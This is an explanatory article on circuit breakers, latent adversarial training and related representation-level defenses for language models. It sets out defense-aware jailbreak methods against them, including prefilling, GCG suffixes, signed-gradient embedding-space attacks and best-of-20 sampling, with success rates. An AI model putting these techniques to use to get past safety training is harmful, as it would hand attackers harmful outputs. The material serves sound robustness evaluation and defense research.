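# Attacks on circuit breakers and other representation-level safety methods by attackers who know the defense

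## How circuit breakers and latent adversarial training work, and what an attacker may know

Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training are methods for making a large language model harder to misuse. Both act on the model's internal representations, whereas ordinary safety training acts on the text it writes. Researchers published the best-known versions of both in 2024 and reported large gains against attacks that had defeated earlier safeguards. But nearly all of those attacks were older than the defenses and so were not designed to defeat them. An attacker who has read the paper describing a defense may do better, though how much better depends on the details of the method and has to be tested.

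### Activations, refusals and jailbreaks

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes through a stack of layers that revise it before the model predicts the next token. The vector for a token at a given layer is that token's representation, or activation. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, write the revision at layer l as

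h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h is the vector, a is what the layer's attention module adds after drawing on earlier tokens, and m is what a small feed-forward network adds. The running vector is called the residual stream because every layer reads from it and adds to it. Most experiments in this field use two small models with downloadable weights, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, which have 32 layers each.

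A model trained only on web text will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers therefore fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples of refusing harmful requests and helping with ordinary ones. This refusal training corrects the model's output, but Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that it leaves intact the internal states that produce harmful answers, so the model can still give those answers if an attacker gets past the refusal.

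A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's refusal. Jailbreaks are usually measured by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. A judge, most often another language model, marks the answers, and the choice of judge can greatly change the ASR. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct with PAIR, a procedure in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request until the target answers it. The ASR was 8.9% according to one judge and 54.0% according to another. Rates are usually comparable within a paper but often not between papers.

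Many attacks target only the first few words of the answer. A model writes one token at a time, each depending on the tokens before it, so an answer that begins by agreeing to a request tends to keep complying. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can write the opening and let the model continue. This method, called prefilling, is crude but effective. With a generic opening, Zou and colleagues raised the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 12.4% to 84.9%.

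An attacker who controls only the request can pursue the same aim by token forcing, that is, by searching for an input after which the model itself is likely to produce a chosen opening. The standard tool is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds a suffix of nonsense-looking tokens to the request and keeps improving it. Write t for the tokens of the request, a for the suffix and y for the chosen opening. GCG searches for the suffix that makes

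−log P(y | t, a)

as small as possible, which amounts to making the opening as probable as possible. Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, so the attacker cannot nudge one slightly and watch the effect. The gradient, which gives the slope of this loss with respect to each input number, offers a rough forecast of which replacement tokens would help. GCG tries out a batch of promising single-token replacements, keeps the best one and starts again. Computing gradients requires the weights, although suffixes found on a small open model can also work on larger proprietary ones, as Yu and colleagues note.

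### Representation rerouting

A model passes through a long sequence of internal states as it writes a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a defender who disrupts those states doesn't need to recognize the attack that led to them. Their main technique for disrupting them is representation rerouting (RR).

The training uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference, and the other has LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Training adjusts only these adapters, using two collections of text.

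The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests with harmful answers, which put the model into the states that training is meant to disrupt. An uncensored language model wrote these examples, and the researchers removed any that were too similar to HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests they planned to test on. If a model already refuses well, a harmful request puts it into a refusing state, which is the wrong state to disrupt. The researchers addressed this by deleting the request and keeping only the harmful answer, so that the model read the text as though the refusal had already failed.

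The retain set contains text the model should process as it did before training. It includes ordinary conversations, harmless requests that look dangerous and, for Llama-3, examples of proper refusals. Without the refusal examples, attacks succeeded somewhat less often, but the model lost more of its general ability.

At every training step both copies read a sample of harmful text. Write r for the frozen copy's representation of a token and r′ for the new copy's. The rerouting loss is

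L_s = ReLU( (r · r′) / (‖r‖ ‖r′‖) )

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU replaces any negative number with 0 and leaves the rest alone. Both copies then read a sample from the retain set, where the loss is the straight-line (L2) distance between the two representations:

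L_r = ‖r − r′‖

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the original model represents some token of a harmful answer as (3, 4) while the new copy represents it as (4, 3). The dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The loss is also 0.96, close to its maximum of 1. If the adapters turn the new copy's vector to (−4, 3), the dot product is −12 + 12 = 0. The vectors are then at right angles, the loss is 0, and this token causes no further change. Turning the vector further, to (−3, −4), would make the cosine negative, but the ReLU would keep the loss at 0, so training doesn't push the vector past a right angle. The vector's length doesn't affect the loss, so (8, 6) gives 0.96 just as (4, 3) does.

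The retain loss is stricter. If the same move from (3, 4) to (4, 3) happened on harmless text, the loss would be √2, about 1.41, and it would fall to 0 only if the representation returned to exactly (3, 4).

The rerouting loss penalizes the new state for pointing in the original direction but doesn't specify where it should point instead. In several thousand dimensions, a vast number of directions are at right angles to the original, and the loss favors none of them. The researchers considered steering the state somewhere meaningful, such as towards a refusal, but left that for later work. Because the loss sets no target, the text often breaks down when a circuit breaker trips. In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) criticize the method because this output is frequently repetitive or meaningless.

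The two losses enter a weighted sum whose weights shift during training. With T steps in total, the loss at step t is

α(1 − t/2T) · L_s + α(t/2T) · L_r

For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues set α to 10 and T to 150. The rerouting loss therefore starts with a weight of about 10, and the retain loss with a weight near 0. Halfway through training, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5. Training first breaks the harmful states, then increasingly repairs the damage to everything else. The whole run took 20 minutes on a single graphics processor.

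The researchers applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20, roughly a third and two thirds of the way up, and placed adapters in layers 0 to 20. They then fed the defended Llama-3 the beginning of a harmful answer and compared its activations with the original model's. The activations differed little at layer 5, but from layer 10 upwards their cosine similarity changed sharply while the model was still reading the supplied text. The activation vectors also often grew much longer, although no term in the loss rewards greater length. In another example, the disruption began only after the model had started to write, so its starting point varies with the prompt.

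### The original results and the claim behind them

Zou and colleagues tested RR with plain harmful requests and nine attacks. The table shows some of the success rates, in percent, and includes R2D2, an adversarially trained Mistral model, for comparison. TAP-Transfer reuses prompts from an automated jailbreaking procedure.

| Attack | Mistral-7B | R2D2 (Mistral) | Mistral-7B with RR | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with RR |
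|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| TAP-Transfer | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

The averages also include attacks on the model's internal representations. One of these attacks optimizes input vectors directly and still succeeded on 9.6% of requests against the defended Llama-3.

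R2D2 was trained on suffixes from GCG, and it resisted GCG slightly better than RR did. Against PAIR and TAP-Transfer, which work very differently, it complied with more than half of all requests. RR was trained on none of these attacks and resisted them more evenly. RR's worst result on Mistral came from PAIR, which needs only the model's replies.

Circuit breakers reduced the models' ability only slightly. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, fell from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama-3. Refusals of harmless requests from real chat logs rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3. The researchers also applied the method to a model that reads images, where it cut the success rate of optimized images from 91.0% to 14.3%, and to an agent forced to begin its answer with a harmful function call, where it cut compliance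 from 82% to 14%. Cygnet, a Llama-3 variant that combines circuit breakers with other control of representations, lowered the average ASR to 0.8%.

These figures were striking in 2024, and Zou and colleagues, who call the method "attack-agnostic", offered an ambitious explanation for them. They argue that the representation a model uses to produce a harmful output does not depend on the attack that elicited it, so disrupting that representation stops every attack, including those not yet invented.

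The argument needs two premises. Every successful attack must lead through states similar to those in the circuit-breaker set, and the training must have disrupted those states wherever they occur. To test how far protection carries over, which bears on the first premise, the researchers in the same paper split their training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each and tested every model on all six. Each model was well protected in its own category. Its protection in other categories depended on how similar they were to its training data, and training on a narrow category such as cybercrime carried over less well than training on a broad one. Although the experiment varied the topic and not the style of attack, it suggests that the disruption reaches about as far as the examples do, which gives an attacker a reason to look for harmful answers that the examples did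 not cover. The researchers also limited their claim to single-turn conversations and chose their training settings using fixed attack prompts.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) developed from ordinary adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model to behave correctly on them. The model learns to resist the kinds of input the developers found, but the space of possible inputs is far too large to search. LAT instead searches for changes to the model's hidden-layer activations that make it fail.

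Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, state it as a minimax problem, one optimization nested inside another. Let f be the part of the network up to a chosen layer and g the rest. For training inputs x with correct answers y, the objective is

min over the weights of Σ max over δ of L( g( f(x) + δ ), y ), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

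In latent adversarial training, an inner search looks for the perturbation δ of the hidden state that maximizes the model's loss on the correct answer, with the length of δ capped at ε. The search uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves δ in the direction that raises the loss and shortens it to ε if it has grown longer. An outer step then updates the weights so that the model gives the correct answer despite the perturbation, and the search starts over on the updated model.

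Suppose that a layer represents some harmful request as (3, 4), and that the later layers produce a refusal whenever the second number exceeds 3.5. With ε = 1, the most damaging perturbation is (0, −1), which moves the state to (3, 3), and the model complies. The outer step might then lower the threshold to 2.5, after which no permitted perturbation would make the model comply with this request. But the model would also start refusing every harmless request whose second number lies between 2.5 and 3.5. Practical versions of LAT include harmless examples in training to limit this over-refusal.

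Latent adversarial training searches the hidden layers because it can find failures there without knowing which input would cause them. Some hidden states correspond to no real input, so the model trains against a wider range of perturbations than text could produce, within a cap on their size. The training gives no assurance beyond that cap, and Casper and colleagues concede that perturbation size is hard to interpret and to choose on principle. They state explicitly that they want to protect against unforeseen failures after release, not against an attacker with access to the hidden states.

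Their version is untargeted, meaning the inner search pushes the model away from the right answer without steering it toward a particular alternative. They tested it on image classification, text classification and text generation, against kinds of attack absent from training and against trojans, which are hidden triggers they had planted beforehand. On images, LAT improved on adversarial training by 68% for unseen attacks and by 68% for trojans triggered by a small patch, but by only 1.5% for trojans triggered by natural features, measured by the area under the curve of ordinary accuracy against robustness. In text classification the advantage was around 1%. In text generation, with Llama-2-7B-chat, LAT removed trojans better than adversarial training on one dataset and worse on another, and both methods entrenched the trojans under some settings. The experiments included no jailbreaks.

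Sheshadri and colleagues brought the method to jailbreaks by giving the inner search a target. For each harmful request they had a refusal c and a harmful answer r. The adversary looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely, by minimizing

−log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

The model then trains, with that perturbation in place, on the same expression with c and r swapped. Another term, computed without perturbation, keeps the model's behavior on harmless requests close to what it was. The perturbations apply only to the request's tokens, at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate cap for each layer.

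On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, further refusal training cut the GCG success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%, and adding targeted LAT cut it to 0.9%. The success rate of prefilling fell from 48.8% to 13.5% and then 6.8%. Refusal training alone raised PAIR's success rate from 8.9% to 14.3%, but adding LAT lowered it to 3.3%. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped from 63.8% to 61.3%. Not all of the improvement can be credited to LAT, because the defended model had also undergone adversarial training on its input vectors, and the Llama-3 experiment had no run with that training alone. An untargeted variant of LAT did about as well or slightly worse against most attacks and much worse against prefilling and GCG, so having a target matters.

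The training took only about nine times as much computation as plain refusal training, while R2D2's method, run on Llama-2, took more than 6,500 times as much. When the researchers red-teamed their own Llama-3 model by hand, they found it fairly hard to jailbreak, but some prompting strategies still worked.

RR and targeted LAT thus give an attacker different things to study. RR trains without an adversary. It alters the states that accompany harmful text and relies on those states recurring. Targeted LAT trains the model to refuse while a simulated adversary of limited strength perturbs the states of the request, but it does not specify what the model's states should be.

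### Two relatives

Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT), from Yu and colleagues, replaces LAT's computationally intensive inner search with a fixed intervention. It estimates the refusal direction, which is the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. During training, it removes that component from the activations on harmful requests, so that the model learns to refuse without its most obvious cue for harmfulness. On Llama-3-8B, this cut the success rate of GCG attacks from 27.1% to 13.3% and of PAIR attacks from 29.9% to 11.5%. ReFAT uses about 1.5 times as many forward passes as ordinary fine-tuning.

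Representation bending (RepBend), introduced in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025), is closer to circuit breakers. Its loss has four terms, which keep safe representations near their original positions, push unsafe representations as far from theirs as possible, pull the representations of unsafe requests together so that the model refuses consistently, and preserve the output on safe text. Across eight attacks, the average ASR was 3.1% on Llama-3-8B and 3.3% on Mistral-7B, compared with 8.0% and 11.7% for the RR models that Zou and colleagues released.

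### What an attacker may know

An attack's success rate depends on both the defense and the attacker, and attackers differ in access and knowledge. A query-only attacker can only send requests and read replies, while a white-box attacker has the weights and so can read activations and compute gradients. Knowledge is separate from access, since a query-only attacker may have read the paper that describes the defense, and a white-box attacker may run a standard attack without finding out how the model was made robust.

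The least demanding test is to replay a fixed set of old attacks. Examples include the hand-written jailbreaks in the table above and three of the benchmarks that Yousefpour and colleagues used, which consist of ready-made jailbreak prompts. Replaying them takes little effort and is a fair way to check whether prompts already in circulation still work, but it doesn't show whether slightly altered versions would.

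A more demanding test runs a generic optimizer against the defended model itself. PAIR rewords its prompts based on the model's replies, and GCG uses gradients computed with the defended weights. Most of the encouraging results for RR, LAT and related methods come from tests of these two kinds. Yi and colleagues refine ReFAT by removing only the components of the refusal direction that vary least between examples. Their problem definition limits the attacker to black-box access.

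A generic optimizer adapts to the model but keeps the objective that worked on undefended models. GCG tries to force a chosen opening, which is an unreliable proxy for a harmful answer under a representation-level defense. Under RR, the model may produce the opening and then become incoherent. Yu and colleagues observed something similar with ReFAT. When they tampered with the trained Llama's internal states, it would begin in a friendly, compliant tone and then decline or explain the danger. A search that counts a likely opening as success stops too early on such a model. A low ASR may therefore mean either that the defense is strong or that the attack was optimizing the wrong quantity.

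An attacker who knows the method can change the goal of the attack. Someone who knows that RR disrupts the states behind harmful text can judge progress by whether the answer stays coherent past its first few words. Someone who knows that the designers claimed protection only for single-turn conversations can try longer ones, which requires no access to the weights. Attacks designed or tuned using knowledge of the defense are called defense-aware, or adaptive.

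An attacker with full access to the defended weights can test every such guess. The attacker can compare the defended model's activations with the original's to find the layer where they diverge, much as Zou and colleagues did when they checked their own work. The attacker can also edit activations while the model runs, or retrain the model. Yousefpour and colleagues found that a model trained with RepBend relearned harmful content after fine-tuning on unsafe data, a weakness RepBend shares with similar methods. The original and RR versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B are all available for download, so attackers can already do this with those models.

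### Why testers assume that the attacker knows the design

Cryptographers have long assumed that the attacker knows the system. The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even when everything about it except the key is public. People can change a key quickly, but a design takes many people to build and years to replace, and it eventually leaks. By this standard, the safety methods described here are exposed, because their designers published the papers and in most cases the code, and a circuit-breaker model has no key. At most, its developer can keep the weights private.

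Machine learning researchers came to the same view after many failures. They had spent years studying adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as photographs, changed so slightly that the right label is still obvious but a classifier gets it wrong. Many defenses looked strong in the papers that introduced them but were broken soon afterwards. In response, more researchers tested their own defenses against adaptive attacks. The share of new defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

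In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether better evaluation habits had produced better defenses. They took thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, all of which the designers claimed could withstand an attacker who knows the architecture and the weights. The designers had run adaptive evaluations of almost all of them. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen, and found that most added no robustness over an undefended baseline. When they contacted the designers, all but one group replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked.

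The attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. The designers' attacks were poorly matched to their defenses. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without working out what breaking their own would require. Others had optimized a loss that was a poor proxy for success, so even a perfect optimizer might have failed to find a working attack.

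One of the thirteen defenses shows how such a mistake arises. It replaced a standard component of the network with one that keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero. Tiny changes to the input then alter which values are kept, so the gradient is no longer a useful guide to finding inputs that fool the classifier. Those inputs still exist, so a tester who relies on the gradient will overestimate the network's robustness.

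Two lessons carry over to language models. First, an attacker's loss should track success. A loss that targets only a forced opening may not, because the model can produce the opening without giving a harmful answer. The second lesson comes from a technique that Tramèr and colleagues found effective against many defenses that try to detect adversarial examples. The attacker takes an ordinary input of another class and crafts an adversarial input whose representation at some inner layer matches it. A defense that relies on harmful and harmless content having different internal representations must therefore account for attackers who make those representations similar.

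The comparison is limited because the thirteen defenses protected classifiers, mostly of images, where an attacker can adjust every input number smoothly. Text gives the attacker much less freedom, and the attacker needs a harmful answer that holds together over many tokens rather than a single wrong label. A defense could therefore, in principle, do better on language than its predecessors did on images. Tramèr and colleagues also insist that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and must be fitted to each defense by hand, so their success against all thirteen is a reason to be suspicious of a new method but does not prove that it will fail.

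*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), points out that a real adversary may put in far more effort than any test team. To compensate, it proposes giving testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a system with deliberately loosened detection thresholds.

A white-box success rate is a poor measure of the daily risk to a developer who keeps the weights on its own servers, because attackers there cannot edit activations. Most people who try to misuse a commercial chatbot see only its replies, and Zou and colleagues themselves describe the attack on input vectors as unrealistically strong. Attackers' lack of knowledge is a much weaker reason to discount the danger. Most of them have never heard of representation rerouting, but reading a published paper takes little effort, and a single capable attacker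 can pass a working method on to many who don't understand it.

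## Optimizing input vectors instead of words

A model uses a lookup table to convert each input token into a vector, called an embedding. In an embedding-space attack, an attacker who has the model's weights bypasses the table and supplies some vectors directly. The attacker appends a block of extra vectors, also called a soft prompt, to those of the request and adjusts their values, which don't have to correspond to any words.

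### Why vectors are easier to search than words

The attack has the same objective as GCG, which is to make a chosen compliant opening as probable as possible, and differs only in searching over input vectors instead of tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix can take 10^100 forms, and the search has to jump from one to another. Vectors vary continuously, so a small enough step against the gradient lowers the loss, and the attacker can change every number in the block at once.

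Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, proposed the attack as a threat specific to open models. At each step they update the added vectors e by

e(new) = e(old) − α · sign(∇L)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction in which each number should move and discards the amount. Suppose the gradient for two of the numbers is (0.001, −2) and α is 0.1. Plain gradient descent would change the first number by 0.0001 and the second by 0.2, whereas the signed version changes both by 0.1. The researchers compared four forms of gradient descent and found this one the most stable. They put no limit on how far the vectors could move.

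On ordinary open models, the attack obtained a harmful answer to every HarmBench request tested. It took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on average, compared with more than 22 minutes for GCG. Although the optimized vectors match no word, the replies were no less fluent than usual on the three ordinary models where the researchers checked. They measured fluency by how predictable the text was to the original model.

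Attackers need to run the model themselves to use this method, so few people can use it on a commercial chatbot, whose interface accepts text and converts it to vectors on the provider's servers. Rounding each optimized vector to the nearest real token turns the attack into text, but it then stops working. Schwinn and colleagues instead used an attacked Llama-2 to write jailbreaks in ordinary language, and 43.6% of the requests they tested this way succeeded.

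### Breaking the circuit-breaker models

Zou and colleagues included an embedding-space attack in their original tests to represent worst-case assumptions about what an attacker can do. It succeeded on 92.1% of requests against the ordinary Mistral model and 80.4% against the ordinary Llama-3. With representation rerouting (RR), the rates were 15.7% and 9.6%.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024) were suspicious of those two low figures because, in other areas of machine learning, an attacker who can change a continuous input without limit nearly always succeeds. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, they re-ran the test with the same published models, code and judge, but made three changes to the attack.

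Schwinn and Geisler replaced the attack's plain gradient descent with signed gradient descent and kept the original learning rate, the factor that converts a gradient into a step. The original attack was very sensitive to this rate. RR may considerably change the size of a model's gradients, so a rate that works on the original model can be useless on the RR model. Signed steps have the same length whatever the size of the gradient.

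They also changed the starting point. The original search began from the vectors for a row of x's. The attack would force the compliant opening, but the model would then write more x's, so the reply was useless even though the optimizer had achieved a low loss. Starting from the vectors of a meaningful instruction fixed this. They used the first instruction they thought of and did no further tuning.

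The new optimizer and starting point together raised the success rate to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama-3 without extra computation. Schwinn and Geisler report results only for the two changes combined, so we don't know how much each contributed.

Finally, they tested several replies per request instead of one. The model wrote a reply every five steps of the search, up to 20 per request, and the request counted as broken if the judge marked any of them harmful. This helps because the loss measures only the opening of a reply, and the vectors that make the opening most likely may not be the ones that lead to a complete answer. Vectors from slightly earlier in the search may work better. With this change, the attack reached a 100% success rate on both models.

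| Embedding-space attack | Mistral-7B with RR | Llama-3-8B with RR |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with up to 20 replies per request | 100% | 100% |

A judge that marks too many replies as harmful could produce such a result on its own, so Schwinn and Geisler read some of the replies themselves. Among 20 random replies, they found one that the judge had wrongly marked harmful, but the attack had succeeded in other replies to the same request. Among 20 replies that the judge had marked harmless, three were harmful. They concluded that the judge had probably not inflated the success rate.

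That is reasonable for a single reply but weaker for the best of 20. If each reply independently had a 5% chance of being a false alarm, 64% of requests (1 − 0.95^20) would have at least one false alarm in 20 replies. A sample of 20 is also too small to estimate the error rate precisely. The rates of 57.2% and 51.7% don't have this weakness, and are enough on their own to overturn the original figures.

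### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Giving the attacker more tries can turn a low success rate into a high one without any improvement in the attack. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 14% and n = 20, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.86^20, or about 0.05, so the attacker succeeds about 95% of the time. A patient attacker may therefore nearly always break a model that is reported to resist 86% of attempts.

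Real tries are seldom independent. Schwinn and Geisler's 20 replies came from one run of the optimizer, at points only five steps apart, where the vectors had changed little. If one reply failed, its neighbors were likely to fail too. Requests also differ in difficulty. An average success rate of 14% could mean that every request has a 14% chance on each try. It could also mean that 14% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, in which case making 20 tries would not raise the rate.

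In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) ran several attacks 20 times on each of 100 requests, using six open models without circuit breakers. Extra runs did not raise the success rate of attacks that make the same change every time. Their own method adds fresh random noise to the request's vectors on each run, so the runs are far closer to independent. It eventually obtained a harmful answer to every request on all six models.

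The formula therefore cannot explain Schwinn and Geisler's last step from about half to 100%, which they had to measure. The measurement suggests that on the remaining requests the search passed through vectors that worked but did not stop at them. Counting the best of 20 replies is fair, since someone who wants one harmful answer can read all 20 and keep the useful one. But this count is more generous than the one in the original test, so the like-for-like comparison is between 9.6% and 51.7%, not between 9.6% and 100%.

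### What the result refutes

The same attack, scored the same way, also reached 100% on Llama-2-7B-chat, Vicuna-7B and an ordinary Mistral-7B. Schwinn and Geisler note that the weakness is not specific to circuit breakers. Because the attack reached 100% on every model, it cannot rank them by robustness. The result refutes the claim that RR withstands unconstrained attacks on the input vectors, but leaves open whether RR makes a model harder to attack with words.

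It does, however, cast doubt on Zou and colleagues' explanation for their results, which is that disrupting the states behind harmful output stops any attack that would lead to them. Some inputs still get harmful answers from the defended models, so either these inputs lead through states that the training never disrupted, or the models can still produce harmful answers from disrupted states. The attack also does not need separate vectors for each request. Schwinn and colleagues optimized one block of vectors on half of the HarmBench requests and tested it on the other half, where it succeeded on 97.5% of requests for Mistral with RR and 96.25% for Llama-3 with RR, compared with 91.6% for the ordinary Llama-2.

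Schwinn and Geisler argue that this attack is useful as a sanity check. If a defense appears to survive an attacker with no constraints, the most likely explanation is that the tester's attack is broken, and the tester should then distrust the results against weaker attackers too. Zou and colleagues consider the attacker in these tests unrealistic, and Schwinn and Geisler agree for closed models.

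*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes a check on robustness tests that comes from image classification. An attacker with no limit on changes can replace the whole picture, so if the classifier still seems robust, the test is faulty. The check fails for text attacks on language models because automated searches over words often succeed far less than 100% of the time, even on undefended models. A failed search may mean only that searching over words is hard. Attacks on input vectors avoid this search, but they require access to the model's weights, so the paper treats them mostly as a development tool.

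The objection is weaker than usual for the two circuit-breaker models, because their weights are public and anyone with a suitable graphics card can run the attack. But someone who has the weights also has other options, including retraining the model, so the main advantage of an embedding-space attack is convenience. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues found that it needed less memory than fine-tuning Llama-2. With one shared block of vectors, it matched fine-tuning's 88.8% success rate in 9 steps, while fine-tuning took 50.

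### How a weak search makes a model look robust

The original 9.6% was a minimum, because a failed attack does not prove that no harmful input exists. At least that share of requests had some block of vectors that would make the model answer them. Readers took the figure as an estimate of the model's weakness, which would have been right only if the search had been close to the best possible.

If the gradients are very small, plain gradient descent barely moves and the loss stays flat, so a failed search can look the same as a search on a model with no weakness to find. Easley and Farquhar (2026) illustrate this in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, which tests a new defense called LIRA. LIRA trains a model to represent a harmful instruction as though it were a similar one that it refuses or answers harmlessly. The paper reports that unrestricted embedding-space attacks "essentially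 always succeed against all methods", including LIRA. To compare the methods, Easley and Farquhar made the attacker ignore every gradient component below a tiny threshold, two millionths for the model Gemma 2 9B. With this restriction, attacks on Gemma succeeded 49.2% of the time against the strongest version of LIRA and 95.3% of the time against the ordinary model.

Easley and Farquhar openly present the threshold as a way to limit how much information the attacker can use. But it also lets a defense score well by making gradients small, even if all the harmful inputs still exist. A tester who accidentally limited the attack in the same way, by choosing a bad learning rate, would report in good faith that the model is robust.

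Too much freedom can also hurt an attack, because the optimizer may satisfy the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose, as it did with the row of x's. The same thing happened when Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues attacked a version of Llama-2 trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They recovered 25.5% of the answers with one added vector per question, but only 20% with 20 vectors. The larger set could force the required opening more exactly but was worse at recovering the text that followed.

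Results for the same type of attack therefore vary widely between papers. Dubey and colleagues ran a soft-prompt attack with 20 runs per request and reached only 58% on Llama-3.1-8B and 70% on Mistral-7B, neither of which had circuit breakers. The same Mistral model complied with 99% of the requests when the researchers simply asked, so the attack's 70% is far below the worst case.

### The image result

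Attackers can also search a continuous space by optimizing images. A model that accepts images uses an encoder to turn each one into vectors, which enter the language model alongside the text vectors. An attacker who has the weights can use gradients to adjust an image's pixels, then submit the result through the same upload feature that ordinary users have.

Zou and colleagues applied RR to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a vision-language model, and reported that it cut compliance under attack from 91.0% to 14.3%. They used 133 harmful requests, each paired with an image, and labeled the answers by hand. The attacker could change each color value in the image by at most 32 on a 0–255 scale, and had 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent to make an affirmative reply likely. RR training adjusted only three layers in the middle of the language model and did not change the image encoder.

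The attack was effective against models without RR. A prompt telling the model to refuse unsafe questions lowered compliance to 12.0% on unmodified images, but optimized images raised it to 96.2%. With RR, the corresponding rates were 2.3% and 14.3%.

No independent team appears to have published a re-test of this result. One would be useful because the embedding-space attack in the same paper also worked well on ordinary models and poorly on defended ones until Schwinn and Geisler adapted it. An attack that succeeds against the original model may still be poorly suited to the defended one. RR might hold up better here than it did against free vectors, since the image attacker had to work through an encoder and stay under a cap on pixel changes. A thorough test would also need a longer search. As an example of current practice, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language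 Models* (2026) runs targeted attacks on other LLaVA models, none with circuit breakers, for 10,000 steps, ten times as many, using an optimizer that adapts its own step size.

### Newer defenses under the same attack

Some later variants of circuit breaking do better against attacks on input vectors, though by how much depends heavily on the judge. Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, set out to give harmful states the destination that the RR loss leaves open. Their replacement for harmful text is a triplet loss:

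ReLU( d(h′, p) − d(h′, h) + m )

Here h is the state in the original model, h′ is the state in the new one, p is the average of the new model's harmful states, d is a distance and m is a margin. Suppose h′ is 4 units from p and 6 from h, and the margin is 5. The loss is 4 − 6 + 5 = 3, and it reaches zero only once h′ is at least 5 units closer to p than to h. Training therefore moves harmful states into one region, away from their original positions. A corresponding loss keeps harmless states near their originals and away from that region. A second version also inserts a small attack network at a random layer and trains it to elicit harmful answers, so that the defense trains on harder examples. This is similar to latent adversarial training (LAT).

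For each of 41 requests, they attacked Llama-3-8B with six settings of the embedding-space attack and kept the most harmful reply. They then scored the replies with the HarmBench judge, which Schwinn and Geisler had also used, and with StrongREJECT, which grades how specific and convincing an answer is.

| Llama-3-8B model | Success rate, HarmBench judge | Success rate, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
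| Original | 100% | 90.2% |
| RR | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| RepBend | 73.2% | 39.0% |
| Triplet loss | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Triplet loss with attack network | 75.6% | 4.9% |

According to the HarmBench judge, RR gives almost no protection against this attack, while according to StrongREJECT it prevents about two thirds of the successes. Simko and colleagues found that the HarmBench judge tends to mark a reply harmful because of its opening, even if the rest is nonsense, and RR produces such replies. Some of the successes in Schwinn and Geisler's 100% may therefore be replies that started to answer the request and then became nonsense, although their reading of 20 replies suggests that most were genuine. StrongREJECT better measures what an attacker gains, but the gap between the two triplet models is only three of the 41 requests.

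The attack's settings mattered as much as the judge. Its StrongREJECT success rate was 20% against RepBend and 2% against RR under one of the six settings, but 2% and 12% under another. Testing only one setting could therefore have made either method look more robust.

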